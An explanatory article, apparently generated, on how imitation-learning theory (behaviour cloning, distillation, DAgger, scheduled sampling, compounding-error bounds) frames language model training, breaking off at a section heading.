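# Imitation learning and sequential decision theory in language model training

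## What does it mean to train a language model by imitation?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act by copying an expert, without seeing any score for its own actions. Its classic applications include self-driving cars and robots. A language model is a neural network that reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It acts in steps, drawing one token after another to write. Most of its training consists of predicting text that someone else produced. For this reason, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats two stages of that training as imitation learning: pretraining on a very large body of text, and later training on chosen responses.

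The label "imitation learning" is useful because the field has theorems about how well a copy performs compared with the original. We need to restate them slightly to apply them to text.

### Text generation as a decision process

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of making decisions in sequence. Each has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) after an action, and a reward, which is a number assigned to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

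*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) calls the Markov decision process (MDP) for text generation the autoregressive MDP. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the model has written "The capital is". The prompt and those three words make up the state. "Canberra" is one of many thousands of possible actions, and choosing it leads with certainty to a state that is one token longer. Because every state contains its whole history, the Markov condition holds automatically, and no state can occur twice in one response.

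An episode is one complete response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), an episode ends when the model generates an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit, and a separate scoring model then assigns a single reward to the whole text. The horizon, H, is the number of actions in an episode, which for text is the number of tokens. The return is the total reward of an episode, and R is the largest value it can take. R can be much smaller than H. For example, if a maths answer receives a reward of 1 for being correct and 0 otherwise, R is 1 whether the solution takes fifty tokens or fifty thousand. R could be as large as H if every token could receive a reward of up to 1.

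A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, so a language model already is one. Writing sₕ for the state before token number h and aₕ for the token itself, the probability that a policy π answers prompt x with response y is a product over the tokens:

π(y | x) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … , up to the last token.

Generating a whole response can also be treated as a single step. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) treats the entire response as one action, which turns text generation into a problem with a horizon of 1. This works because the transitions are deterministic and the reward attaches to the complete response. Both descriptions are correct, but only the token-by-token one can be used to study how errors build up along a response, because the other has just one step.

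Imitation involves two policies. The teacher, which may be a person or another model, is the policy to copy, and the student is the policy in training. (Papers on imitation learning usually say "expert" and "learner".) The student's policy class is the set of all policies it can represent. For a neural network of fixed design, this set contains one policy for each setting of the weights. Although the student never observes the reward, which is absent from the data, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, state the goal as minimizing the gap between the teacher's expected return and the student's. The teacher need not be optimal, so a student that perfectly copies a mediocre teacher has fully succeeded.

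### Next-token prediction as behaviour cloning

The most direct way to copy a teacher is to record its episodes and treat each recorded state as a question whose right answer is the action the teacher took. This is behaviour cloning. For text, with S(a | s) as the student's probability for token a in state s, the loss on one response is

loss = − Σₕ log S(aₕ | sₕ).

The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for next-token prediction. Each teacher token adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave it, so a token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes the loss in this form, with states and actions coming from a fixed dataset.

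The loss, summed over tokens, equals −log S(y | x), the negative log probability of the whole response. This is because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the response. Kim and Rush (2016) pointed out in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* that the word-level and sentence-level losses in machine translation are the same for this reason. Minimising the loss therefore means choosing the policy that makes the recorded responses most probable as wholes, which is called maximum likelihood. Foster and colleagues use the same fact for decision processes in general. There the probability of an episode also includes the transition probabilities, but these do not depend on the policy, so they do not affect which policy is best.

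A third description comes from averaging the loss over everything the teacher might write. With T for the teacher's probabilities,

average of −log S(y | x) = entropy of T + KL(T ‖ S), where KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(y | x) log ( T(y | x) / S(y | x) ),

and the sum runs over all possible responses. The entropy measures how unpredictable the teacher's own text is, and training the student cannot change it. What training can reduce is the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Because the average runs over the teacher's outputs, this direction has the name forward KL. So next-token cross-entropy on a teacher's responses is behaviour cloning, maximum likelihood and forward-KL minimisation at once. The last of these holds for the average over all possible responses. A finite dataset only estimates that average, and a student can fit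 the recorded responses closely while its forward KL to the teacher stays large.

Every state in the loss comes from text the teacher wrote. When the student later writes alone, the states contain its own tokens, including its mistakes. Those mistakes may lead to further ones, a problem called compounding error.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to a pretrained model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows why developers want it with an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model. It completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then went on to produce text about the governor of Florida, federal funding and the Gregorian calendar. It was continuing a document, because its training had not singled out question answering as the task. For SFT, developers collect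 prompts, obtain a good response to each, and continue training with the loss above, usually counting only the response tokens. Lambert places SFT alongside two other kinds of training after pretraining, one based on human preferences and one that rewards answers a program can check.

The responses may come from people or from a stronger model. If they come from a model, SFT is also a form of distillation, training a student model to match a teacher model's outputs or token probabilities. This is common for reasoning models. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes SFT of models with around 32 billion parameters on worked solutions from much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Developers typically cut off solutions longer than 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, so the student may never be trained on the endings of the longest ones.

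Distillation began with training on probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. It may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. A student network trained only on the label "BMW" doesn't learn this. Hinton and his colleagues therefore trained small networks on all of a large network's probabilities, after dividing its raw scores by a "temperature" that evens out the probabilities so that the small ones count for more. On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every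 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one parameter that made the student too reluctant to answer "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

For text, matching probabilities means comparing the student's and teacher's next-token distributions at every position. Training adjusts the student's logits, the raw scores that a final step turns into probabilities. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) shows that the gradient of forward KL with respect to the logit of token v is S(v) − T(v), where S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities the student and teacher give that token. In SFT on the teacher's text, the gradient is S(v) − 1 for the token the teacher drew and S(v) for all the others, which also averages to S(v) − T(v) over the teacher's draws. The two procedures therefore have the same target on text sampled from the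 teacher, but matching full probabilities approaches it with less noise.

SFT needs only text, which any model that answers prompts can supply, but comparing probabilities requires access to the teacher's internal numbers. The comparison is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, so Piskorz and colleagues take each teacher and student from one model family. Comparing probabilities also involves a large volume of numbers, so the training loss in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps only the top 16 tokens at each position.

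Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences, which involves a sum over exponentially many of them. They could have estimated the sum by sampling from the teacher, but instead they trained the student on a single translation per sentence, found by beam search, which extends several promising partial outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable. For German to English, that translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, so the student was imitating the teacher combined with a search procedure rather than the teacher's distribution. This probably explains why the student, to their surprise, translated well by taking the most probable word each time and no longer seemed to need the search. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, notes that the method also has the practical advantage of needing no human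 translations of the training sentences.

All the procedures so far are offline imitation when they run on recorded teacher episodes, whether the feedback is a token or a list of probabilities. In online imitation, the student acts and the teacher gives feedback on the states the student reaches. In Foster and colleagues' setup, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each of those states. The leading online method for language models is on-policy distillation, which *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines as training with teacher guidance on text the student generated.

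### Measuring the distance between teacher and student

Since the student is trained without the reward, any guarantee about its return has to come from its closeness to the teacher. The most natural measure of closeness is total variation distance, which is half the sum of |T(y) − S(y)| over all responses y. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never produce the same response. If returns lie between 0 and 1, total variation equals the most expected return the student could lose relative to the teacher under any reward function. The loss is largest when the reward is 1 for each response that is more probable under the teacher and 0 for the rest. If returns lie between 0 and R, the largest possible loss is R times the total variation. This identity holds for text because the final state records the entire response, so a reward can depend on all of it.

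Proofs about behaviour cloning mostly use a related distance, the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√T(y) − √S(y))² over all responses. If either distance is small, the other must be small too, though its bound may shrink only as the square root of the first. Foster and colleagues favour Hellinger distance because maximum likelihood controls it well. The squared Hellinger distance always lies between 0 and 2, whereas KL can be infinite if the student gives zero probability to a single response the teacher might write.

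KL has a second direction. Reverse KL, KL(S ‖ T), swaps the two policies and so averages over the student's outputs:

KL(S ‖ T) = Σ S(y | x) log ( S(y | x) / T(y | x) ).

Both directions break up into tokens by the chain rule. The logarithm of a ratio of products is a sum of logarithms of ratios, one per token. Averaging each of these first over the next token and then over the text before it gives

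KL(T ‖ S) for whole responses = Σₕ average, over teacher-written text up to position h, of the next-token KL(T ‖ S).

A forward KL of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over a thousand tokens. This also works for responses of different lengths, because we can pad the short ones with a dummy token on which both policies agree, which adds zero. The same rule holds for reverse KL, but with student-written text and the next-token KL(S ‖ T). Piskorz and colleagues stress that the other two combinations, forward KL on student-written text and reverse KL on teacher-written text, match neither whole-response divergence. Both can still be used as training losses, because who writes the text and which direction of KL to compute are separate choices. Many implementations divide each response's loss by its length, which also breaks the exact equality with the whole-response KL.

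### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the teacher gives them probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The student can represent only two policies. One is uniform, giving each answer probability 1/3, and the other gives the first answer 0.96 and each of the others 0.02.

| Measure | Uniform student | Concentrated student |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL | 0.68 | 0.58 |
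| Total variation | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Minimising forward KL selects the uniform student, and minimising reverse KL selects the concentrated one. The concentrated student does badly on forward KL because it almost never gives the third answer, which the teacher gives about half the time. That answer contributes 0.49 × log(0.49/0.02), or about 1.57, and the first answer contributes −0.33, for a total of 1.24. Under reverse KL the same omission adds no penalty, since the third answer is weighted by the student's probability of only 0.02. The uniform student does worse on reverse KL because it often gives the middle answer, which adds about 0.94. Forward KL is therefore called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the teacher's distribution. *E²-OPSD* (2026) explains the names by noting that forward KL grows without bound as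 the student's probability goes to zero on something the teacher does, and reverse KL does so as the teacher's probability goes to zero on something the student does.

Which student is better depends on the reward. If the first and third answers are both correct, the teacher and the concentrated student are each right 98% of the time, and the uniform student 67%. If only the third is correct, the teacher is right 49% of the time, the uniform student 33%, and the concentrated student 2%. The first case is the worst for the uniform student, which loses 0.31 relative to the teacher, and the second is the worst for the concentrated student, which loses 0.47. These losses equal the students' total variation distances from the teacher.

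Language models show the same tendency. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied the direction of KL and the source of the text separately. Forward KL raised the entropy of the student's output and reverse KL lowered it. Each curve comes from a single training run, but the result held with every teacher and on both teacher-written and student-written text. Changing who wrote the text had an effect two to three times smaller than changing the direction of KL.

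The two directions disagree in the example only because the student's policy class excludes the teacher's policy, (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). If the class included it, all four measures would be zero at that policy, and minimizing any of them would select it. A problem is realizable if the teacher's policy lies in the student's policy class and misspecified if it does not. This depends on whether some setting of the weights could represent the teacher's policy, not on whether training will find that setting. Rohatgi and colleagues mention distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a likely case of misspecification. The setup used by Zhang and colleagues is realizable by construction, because they improved a model by reinforcement learning and then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model.

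## How did imitation learning come to frame language model training?

Language researchers have borrowed both algorithms and vocabulary from imitation learning. The algorithms change what a model trains on, while the vocabulary redescribes ordinary next-token prediction without changing the procedure. The algorithms, which were borrowed first, address a difficulty that was already clear in a self-driving van, one of the earliest systems to imitate a person.

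### Learning to steer from a human driver

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, described in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989), learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct turn, rather than by imitating a human driver. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a human driver's steering, but warned that the network would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

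He soon built such a version and presented it in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and learned to output the driver's current steering direction. Since a good driver stays in the middle of the road, the recordings contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each image in software to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be off-centre or at an angle. For each one, he calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the driver's intended path. After about five minutes of training on a person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at up to its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

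The method worked because simple geometry gives the right answer for a position the driver was never in. There is no such formula for text, so much of the later work looked for another source of feedback for the states a student reaches by itself.

Others applied the same approach to flying. *Behavioural Cloning*, a University of New South Wales web page, describes a system for aircraft simulators and lists publications going back to 1992.

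### Labelling a sentence as a series of decisions

Structured prediction means predicting an output with many interdependent parts, such as a part of speech for every word in a sentence. A common method chose the labels from left to right and used each label as an input to the next choice. In training, the previous label was always the correct one, but in use it was the model's own guess. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) cites a theorem by Matti Kääriäinen that for some sequences of yes-or-no labels, the model gets nearly half the labels wrong if the sequence is long enough, however rarely it errs when it sees the correct previous label.

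Their algorithm, SEARN (from "search" and "learn"), treats labelling as a series of decisions. They call the classifier that makes the decisions a policy, a term they took from reinforcement learning. SEARN starts with a policy that reads the correct labels, which are available for the training data, and gradually replaces it with one that does not need them:

1. Run the current policy over each training sentence and record the states it passes through. A state is the sentence plus the labels chosen so far.
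2. In each state, try every possible next label, let the current policy finish the sequence, and measure the loss of the result. The cost of a label is the difference between its loss and that of the best alternative.
3. Train a classifier to choose low-cost labels in those states.
4. Form a new policy that uses this classifier with some probability and the old policy otherwise, then repeat.

The final policy leaves out the original policy that read the labels. Learned classifiers produce a growing share of the states during training, so the training data include the consequences of their mistakes. Daumé and colleagues describe structured prediction as reinforcement learning in a "degenerate world" where every observation is available at the start. The same is true of the autoregressive decision process for text, where the model's own tokens are the only new input after the prompt.

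*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) made the connection with imitation explicit. Its algorithm, DAgger, runs the student, asks the teacher what it would have done in each state the student visited, adds the answers to the data and retrains. The paper proves a limit on how fast errors build up. In one experiment, the student learned to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program. A student trained only on the planner's games often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them. Training on more of the planner's games did not help. Under DAgger, the student got stuck during training, the planner labelled those states, and the student learned to get free.

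Ross and colleagues also applied DAgger to recognizing handwritten words letter by letter. Following Daumé and colleagues, they treated this as a degenerate form of imitation learning, in which an action's only effect is to become an input to later predictions. A classifier that predicted each letter separately was right 82% of the time. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct letter supplied during training, raised accuracy to 83.6%. DAgger raised it to 85.5%, and some versions of SEARN did about as well. The gains were small, but only one input depended on the classifier's own predictions, so a mistake had a limited effect on later ones.

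The teacher's job is also trivial in handwriting recognition. The fourth letter of a word is the same whatever the student guessed for the third, so the recorded label is right in every state. In a translation or a caption, however, the best next word depends on the words already written. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) observed in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* that computing the best next word for an arbitrary beginning is generally intractable.

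### Scheduled sampling

By 2015, recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, were writing translations and image captions. They had the same mismatch between training and use. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed to reduce it by sometimes feeding the network its own predictions during training in place of tokens from the training data.

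For each recorded caption, the network predicts the first token, and the loss compares this prediction with the recorded first token. Before each later prediction, the algorithm flips a biased coin. With probability ε the network receives the previous recorded token as input, and otherwise it receives a token drawn from its own previous prediction. In either case, the loss compares the new prediction with the recorded token at that position. The "schedule" gradually reduces ε from 1, at which training is ordinary next-token prediction, towards 0, at which the network receives only its own tokens. Recorded tokens dominate at first because an untrained network would produce random ones.

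On a standard captioning dataset, the method raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions in sequences of up to four words, from 28.8 to 30.6. A system that used it ranked first in a 2015 captioning competition. The gradual schedule mattered, since a network that received only its own tokens from the start scored 11.2. Flipping one coin per caption instead of one per token gave similarly poor results.

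It is less clear whether the network improved because it practiced on its own mistakes. When Bengio and colleagues replaced tokens with uniformly random words, they got about a fifth of the gain on BLEU-4 and half of it on CIDEr, another measure of overlap. Some of the benefit therefore came from making the previous token less reliable. Scheduled sampling also improved a parser trained on 40,000 sentences, but Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether it had reduced the mismatch or just overfitting.

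The method also has a practical drawback. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) notes that the method is inherently sequential because each replacement token depends on the tokens before it, whereas ordinary next-token training has all its inputs in advance.

### Huszár's objection

Bengio and colleagues cited SEARN and DAgger as related work, but scheduled sampling leaves out the step in which a teacher labels the student's states. It uses the recorded token as the target even when that token no longer fits what the model has written. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the recorded sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth recorded word is "walk", so the model is trained to write "walk" again.

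Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this is a flaw in the objective itself, which no amount of data would remove. His argument uses sequences of two symbols. Suppose the data consist of "New York" and "Los Angeles", equally often, and ε has reached 0. The network draws "New" or "Los" as its first word regardless of which phrase it is training on. After it draws "New", the target is "York" half the time and "Angeles" half the time. The loss is lowest when the network gives each a probability of 1/2, so a network that minimises it will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. A network with the true distribution would have infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to "Angeles" after "New", and "Angeles" is sometimes the target there.

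For the general case, let T be the distribution of the data, S the student's distribution and z the first symbol. In the limit of unlimited data, the objective is, up to a constant,

KL(T₁ ‖ S₁) + ε × average over z from T₁ of KL(T₂|z ‖ S₂|z) + (1 − ε) × average over z from S₁ of KL(T₂ ‖ S₂|z).

Here T₂|z is the distribution of the second symbol given the first, and T₂ is its distribution over the whole dataset. T₂ appears in the last term because the student's first symbol carries no information about which sequence was recorded. The first two terms are zero when S equals T, but the last is zero only when the student ignores the first symbol, so for any ε between 0 and 1 the best student is a compromise between the two. At ε = 0.5 in the example, it writes "York" after "New" with probability 3/4, so a quarter of its phrases are wrong. DAgger does not have this flaw because a teacher asked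 what follows "New" would answer "York", whichever phrase came from the data.

Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a network towards ignoring its previous output and learning which symbols are common at each position. The speech experiments by Bengio and colleagues fit this account. Their baseline network labelled short slices of audio with a 15.0% error rate when given the correct previous labels, and 46.0% when it had to use its own. With the best schedule, the rates were 34.3% and 34.5%, nearly equal, as one would expect if the network had mostly stopped using the previous labels. Ignoring them works well in speech because the audio gives strong evidence about every label. A captioning network has only one image for the whole sentence and depends more on the words it has already produced, which may be why training only on its own tokens did so much damage there.

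If the objective is wrong, the competition result needs another explanation. Huszár speculated that training had stopped at a better network before reaching the objective's minimum. He also explained the odd text differently, blaming the mode-covering tendency of forward KL, and preferred reverse KL for realistic output. But he considered reverse KL impractical as a training objective because it requires the probability of the model's own text under the true distribution, and a dataset provides only samples from that distribution. Distillation from a language model removes this obstacle because the teacher can assign a probability to any text the student generates.

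### Rewards for whole sequences

Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook called the mismatch "exposure bias" because training exposes the model only to the data, not to its own predictions. They also objected that the next-word loss covers one word at a time, while researchers evaluate the finished text with measures such as BLEU. Both problems disappear if the model writes a complete sentence during training and receives that sentence's BLEU score as a reward.

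They started from REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't need a teacher to supply the correct word. It takes the gradient of cross-entropy training, replaces the recorded word with the one the model sampled, and multiplies the result by r − r̄, where r is the sentence's reward and r̄ is an estimate of the expected reward. Training then makes the sentence's words more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse.

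REINFORCE can only reinforce what the model already writes. With about 10,000 words to choose from at each step, a randomly initialised network almost never writes a sentence worth rewarding, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to work at all from that starting point. Their solution, MIXER, begins with ordinary cross-entropy training. It then uses REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each sentence and cross-entropy for the rest, and gradually extends the REINFORCE part back to the beginning. They credit DAgger and scheduled sampling as sources for this gradual move from given text to text the model writes itself.

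| Task and measure | Cross-entropy | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline writing (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU-4) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning (BLEU-4) | 27.80 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the best score on all three tasks, but it changes both the source of the text and the objective, so its results alone cannot show how much harm exposure bias did. The scheduled sampling scores help a little, because that method uses no reward. It achieved most of MIXER's improvement in translation but made headline writing worse. Optimising one measure directly also lowered the score on another. A headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, well below the 8.16 from plain cross-entropy training.

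### The vocabulary reaches post-training

The next step adopted imitation learning's language and its concern about propagating errors, but not its online algorithms. Kim and Rush wanted a small translation model to "mimic the teacher's actions" over whole sentences, where the teacher was a larger model, partly because wrong predictions can propagate when the small model translates by itself. Their method was behaviour cloning with the larger model as the expert. The student trained only on the teacher's translations and never generated its own during training, so every state it saw came from the teacher.

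*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied the terms "imitation learning" and "behavior cloning" to a large language model. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching and navigating the web through a text-based browser. People could do the same task, so the researchers trained the model on human demonstrations. The best system generated multiple answers to each question and kept the one scored highest by a separate model trained to predict human preferences. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. Behavior cloning alone aims only to match the demonstrators, so the selection step probably accounts for much of this advantage.

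The imitation vocabulary fits WebGPT better than it fits plain text generation. A search returns pages the model did not write, so its actions affect what it sees, much as a driver's do. OpenAI applied similar language to ordinary responses in InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. People wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them before moving on to human preferences and reinforcement learning. OpenAI called this stage supervised fine-tuning, but it also called the answers "demonstrations" and the resulting model a "policy". The training step was still next-token prediction. As with MIXER, this stage gave reinforcement learning a reasonable policy to start from.

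Once researchers describe fine-tuning as behaviour cloning, they can ask whether another imitation algorithm would work better. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains the model to maximize it. The method can be written as next-token prediction with an added term that links successive steps. In fine-tuning, it kept the model's responses more diverse than behaviour cloning did while maintaining task performance, and it could do so on a fixed dataset.

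Song and Zheng trace the motivation for on-policy distillation to DAgger, since in both methods the teacher guides the student on states the student has reached. Unlike scheduled sampling, on-policy distillation can use a new prediction from the teacher after any text the student writes, although that prediction may be poor if the text is unlike anything the teacher would produce.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls imitation learning "the dominant paradigm through which we understand language model training". This is the judgement of researchers who work on imitation theory, and it is stronger than the claim in the 2024 paper on inverse reinforcement learning that most language model training builds on imitation. Sriraman and colleagues also point to a conflict between theory and practice. For years, the two seemed to agree that behaviour cloning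 was a poor choice for long tasks, because its worst-case loss grew with the square of the horizon. Foster and colleagues then proved that, under suitable conditions, its guarantee need not get worse with the horizon. Yet in practice, students that receive feedback on their own outputs still often do better than those trained by behaviour cloning.

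## Why might small errors grow over a long output?

Because errors compound, even a very accurate student can get a much lower return than its teacher. Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out the worst case in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and on the states the teacher visits, the student picks a different action from the teacher with average probability ε. The student's expected return can then fall short of the teacher's by up to order εH². In ordinary classification, where one mistake has no effect on the next question, a model with error rate ε makes about εH mistakes on H questions. The extra factor of H arises because, when actions are taken in sequence, one mistake can affect all the steps after it.

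### Proving the quadratic bound

Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, published at about the same time, gives a similar analysis with a short argument. We first assume that the teacher is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state.

1. Let the teacher run an episode, and at each state check what the student would have done. The chance of a disagreement, averaged over the H steps, is ε.
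2. The chance of at least one disagreement in the episode is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is εH.
3. If the two never disagree, the student acting alone would have produced the same episode and earned the same return.
4. If they disagree somewhere, we know nothing about what the student does afterwards. At worst the teacher earns R, the largest possible return, and the student earns 0.
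5. The expected loss is therefore at most R × εH. With a reward of up to 1 per step, R = H and the bound is εH².

Step 4 gives a looser bound than necessary, because the student keeps any reward it earned before its first error. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, count only the steps after an error and get εH(H − 1)/2, which is roughly half as large but still quadratic in H.

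Language models usually draw their tokens at random, so two policies can disagree without either making an error. If two identical policies each write "big" half the time and "large" half the time, half of their independent draws will differ. The proof can avoid counting these differences as errors by linking the draws so that they match as often as possible. The chance of a disagreement is then the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions, and the rest of the proof holds with ε as the average of that distance. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, but point out that it gives poor guarantees for a student that learns from data. The estimated distance shrinks only as √(A/N), where A is the number of possible actions and N the number of recorded episodes, and a language model has many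 thousands of possible tokens.

### A process that reaches the bound

Ross and Bagnell showed with a three-state example that the bound is tight. From the start state, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the agent stays in whichever state it reaches until the episode ends. The good choice earns 1 at every step and the bad choice earns 0. The teacher always chooses well and collects H. The student chooses badly with probability εH on the first step and copies the teacher after that, so its error rate averaged over the episode is ε. Its expected loss is εH × H, which equals the bound.

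Errors can also do a lot of damage when they are spread evenly over the episode. Ross and colleagues give the formula behind Kääriäinen's result on yes-or-no labels, for a model that has error rate ε when it sees the correct previous label but must use its own:

expected mistakes = H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

Small errors can grow when a model predicts each label from its own previous one. Suppose a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and labels each position by whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The next label is easy to work out from the previous one, but an error makes every later label wrong until another error reverses them back. With an error probability of ε = 0.001 per label and a length of H = 1,000 labels, the model gets about 284 labels wrong on average. If it saw the correct previous label every time, it would get an average of one wrong.

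### One error per thousand tokens

Suppose a student has probability ε = 0.001 of making an error on each token of a response of H = 1,000 tokens, and earns one unit per token until its first error and nothing afterwards. The chance that it makes no error is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate the expected loss using the probability that the first error falls on step h, which is ε(1 − ε)^(h−1), and the H − h + 1 units lost if it does. Summing over all steps gives an expected loss of about 368 units. The bound εH² is 1,000 here, which is the largest possible loss.

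If each error adds one unit of loss and the student then performs as well as before, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × 1, or one unit.

| Error rate per token | Tokens | Chance of no error | Expected loss, no recovery | Expected loss, one unit per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 368 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 48 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.82 | 187 | 0.2 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss without recovery but only doubles it with recovery. The quadratic growth can't continue indefinitely because the student can lose at most H. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two loss columns better describes a real language model.

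Many tasks reward only the final answer, so the largest possible return, R, is 1. The bound R × εH then becomes εH, which grows linearly with H, but long outputs are no safer. If ε = 0.001, H = 1,000, the teacher is always right and any error ruins the answer, the student is wrong 63% of the time. With a reward on every token, it would lose only 37% of the total, because a student that makes an error at token 990 keeps the rewards for the first 989 tokens. When only the final answer counts, the same error forfeits everything. As a share of R, the bound is εH in both cases. The quadratic bound has a second factor of H only because a longer episode has more reward to lose.

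The number of tokens may also be the wrong measure of length. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) suggests using an effective horizon, such as how long any one mistake can propagate. If the 1,000 tokens are fifty unrelated answers of 20 tokens each, an error can add at most 20 units of loss, and the expected loss is at most 20.

### The performance difference lemma

The gap between a loss of 368 and a loss of 1 depends on what happens after an error. The performance difference lemma makes this exact. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for endless processes in which later rewards count for less, and it has a simple form for episodes of fixed length. Write J(T) and J(S) for the expected returns of the teacher and the student. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from state s onwards if the next action is a and the teacher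 makes every choice after that. Then

J(T) − J(S) = Σₕ average, over the states s that the student reaches at step h, of [ Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, student's action) ].

Ross and colleagues prove a result of this kind by considering outputs in which the student writes the first k tokens and the teacher writes the rest. The teacher writes everything at k = 0, and the student does at k = H. Raising k from h − 1 to h changes only who chooses token h, since in both cases the student writes the tokens before it and the teacher writes the tokens after it. The resulting change in expected return is the term for step h, and these changes add up to the full difference in expected return between teacher and student.

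The bracket is zero wherever the two agree. Where they disagree, it is the price of one wrong action if the teacher takes over afterwards. Recoverability, written μ, is the largest value this price can take in any state. The lemma then gives

expected loss ≤ μ × H × (the student's error rate on the states it reaches itself).

With μ = 1 and the numbers above, this is a loss of one unit. But behaviour cloning minimises the error rate only on states the teacher reaches, which differs from the error rate in this bound.

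The lemma holds for any two policies, so we can swap their roles. The average then runs over the teacher's states, where behaviour cloning keeps errors rare, but the harm from an error now depends on how well the student would carry on after it. Behaviour cloning provides no information about that, since the student has had no practice in such states. To be safe, we have to assume that any error could do the maximum possible harm, which brings back R × εH. A teacher's ability to recover from mistakes therefore doesn't help a student that has never seen it recover.

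*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives three small processes that separate these cases. It uses a home state with no penalty, while every other state has a penalty of 1 per step. The teacher takes one action in the home state and a different one everywhere else.

- In the easiest process, the teacher's action leads straight back home after a mistake. The teacher never leaves home, though, so its recordings contain no example of that action. A student trained only on them can stay away for the rest of the episode, and its loss can still be of order εH².
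- If getting home takes k steps, behaviour cloning can again lose order εH², while DAgger loses order kεH.
- If there is no way home, every method can lose order εH².

### Errors that can and cannot be repaired

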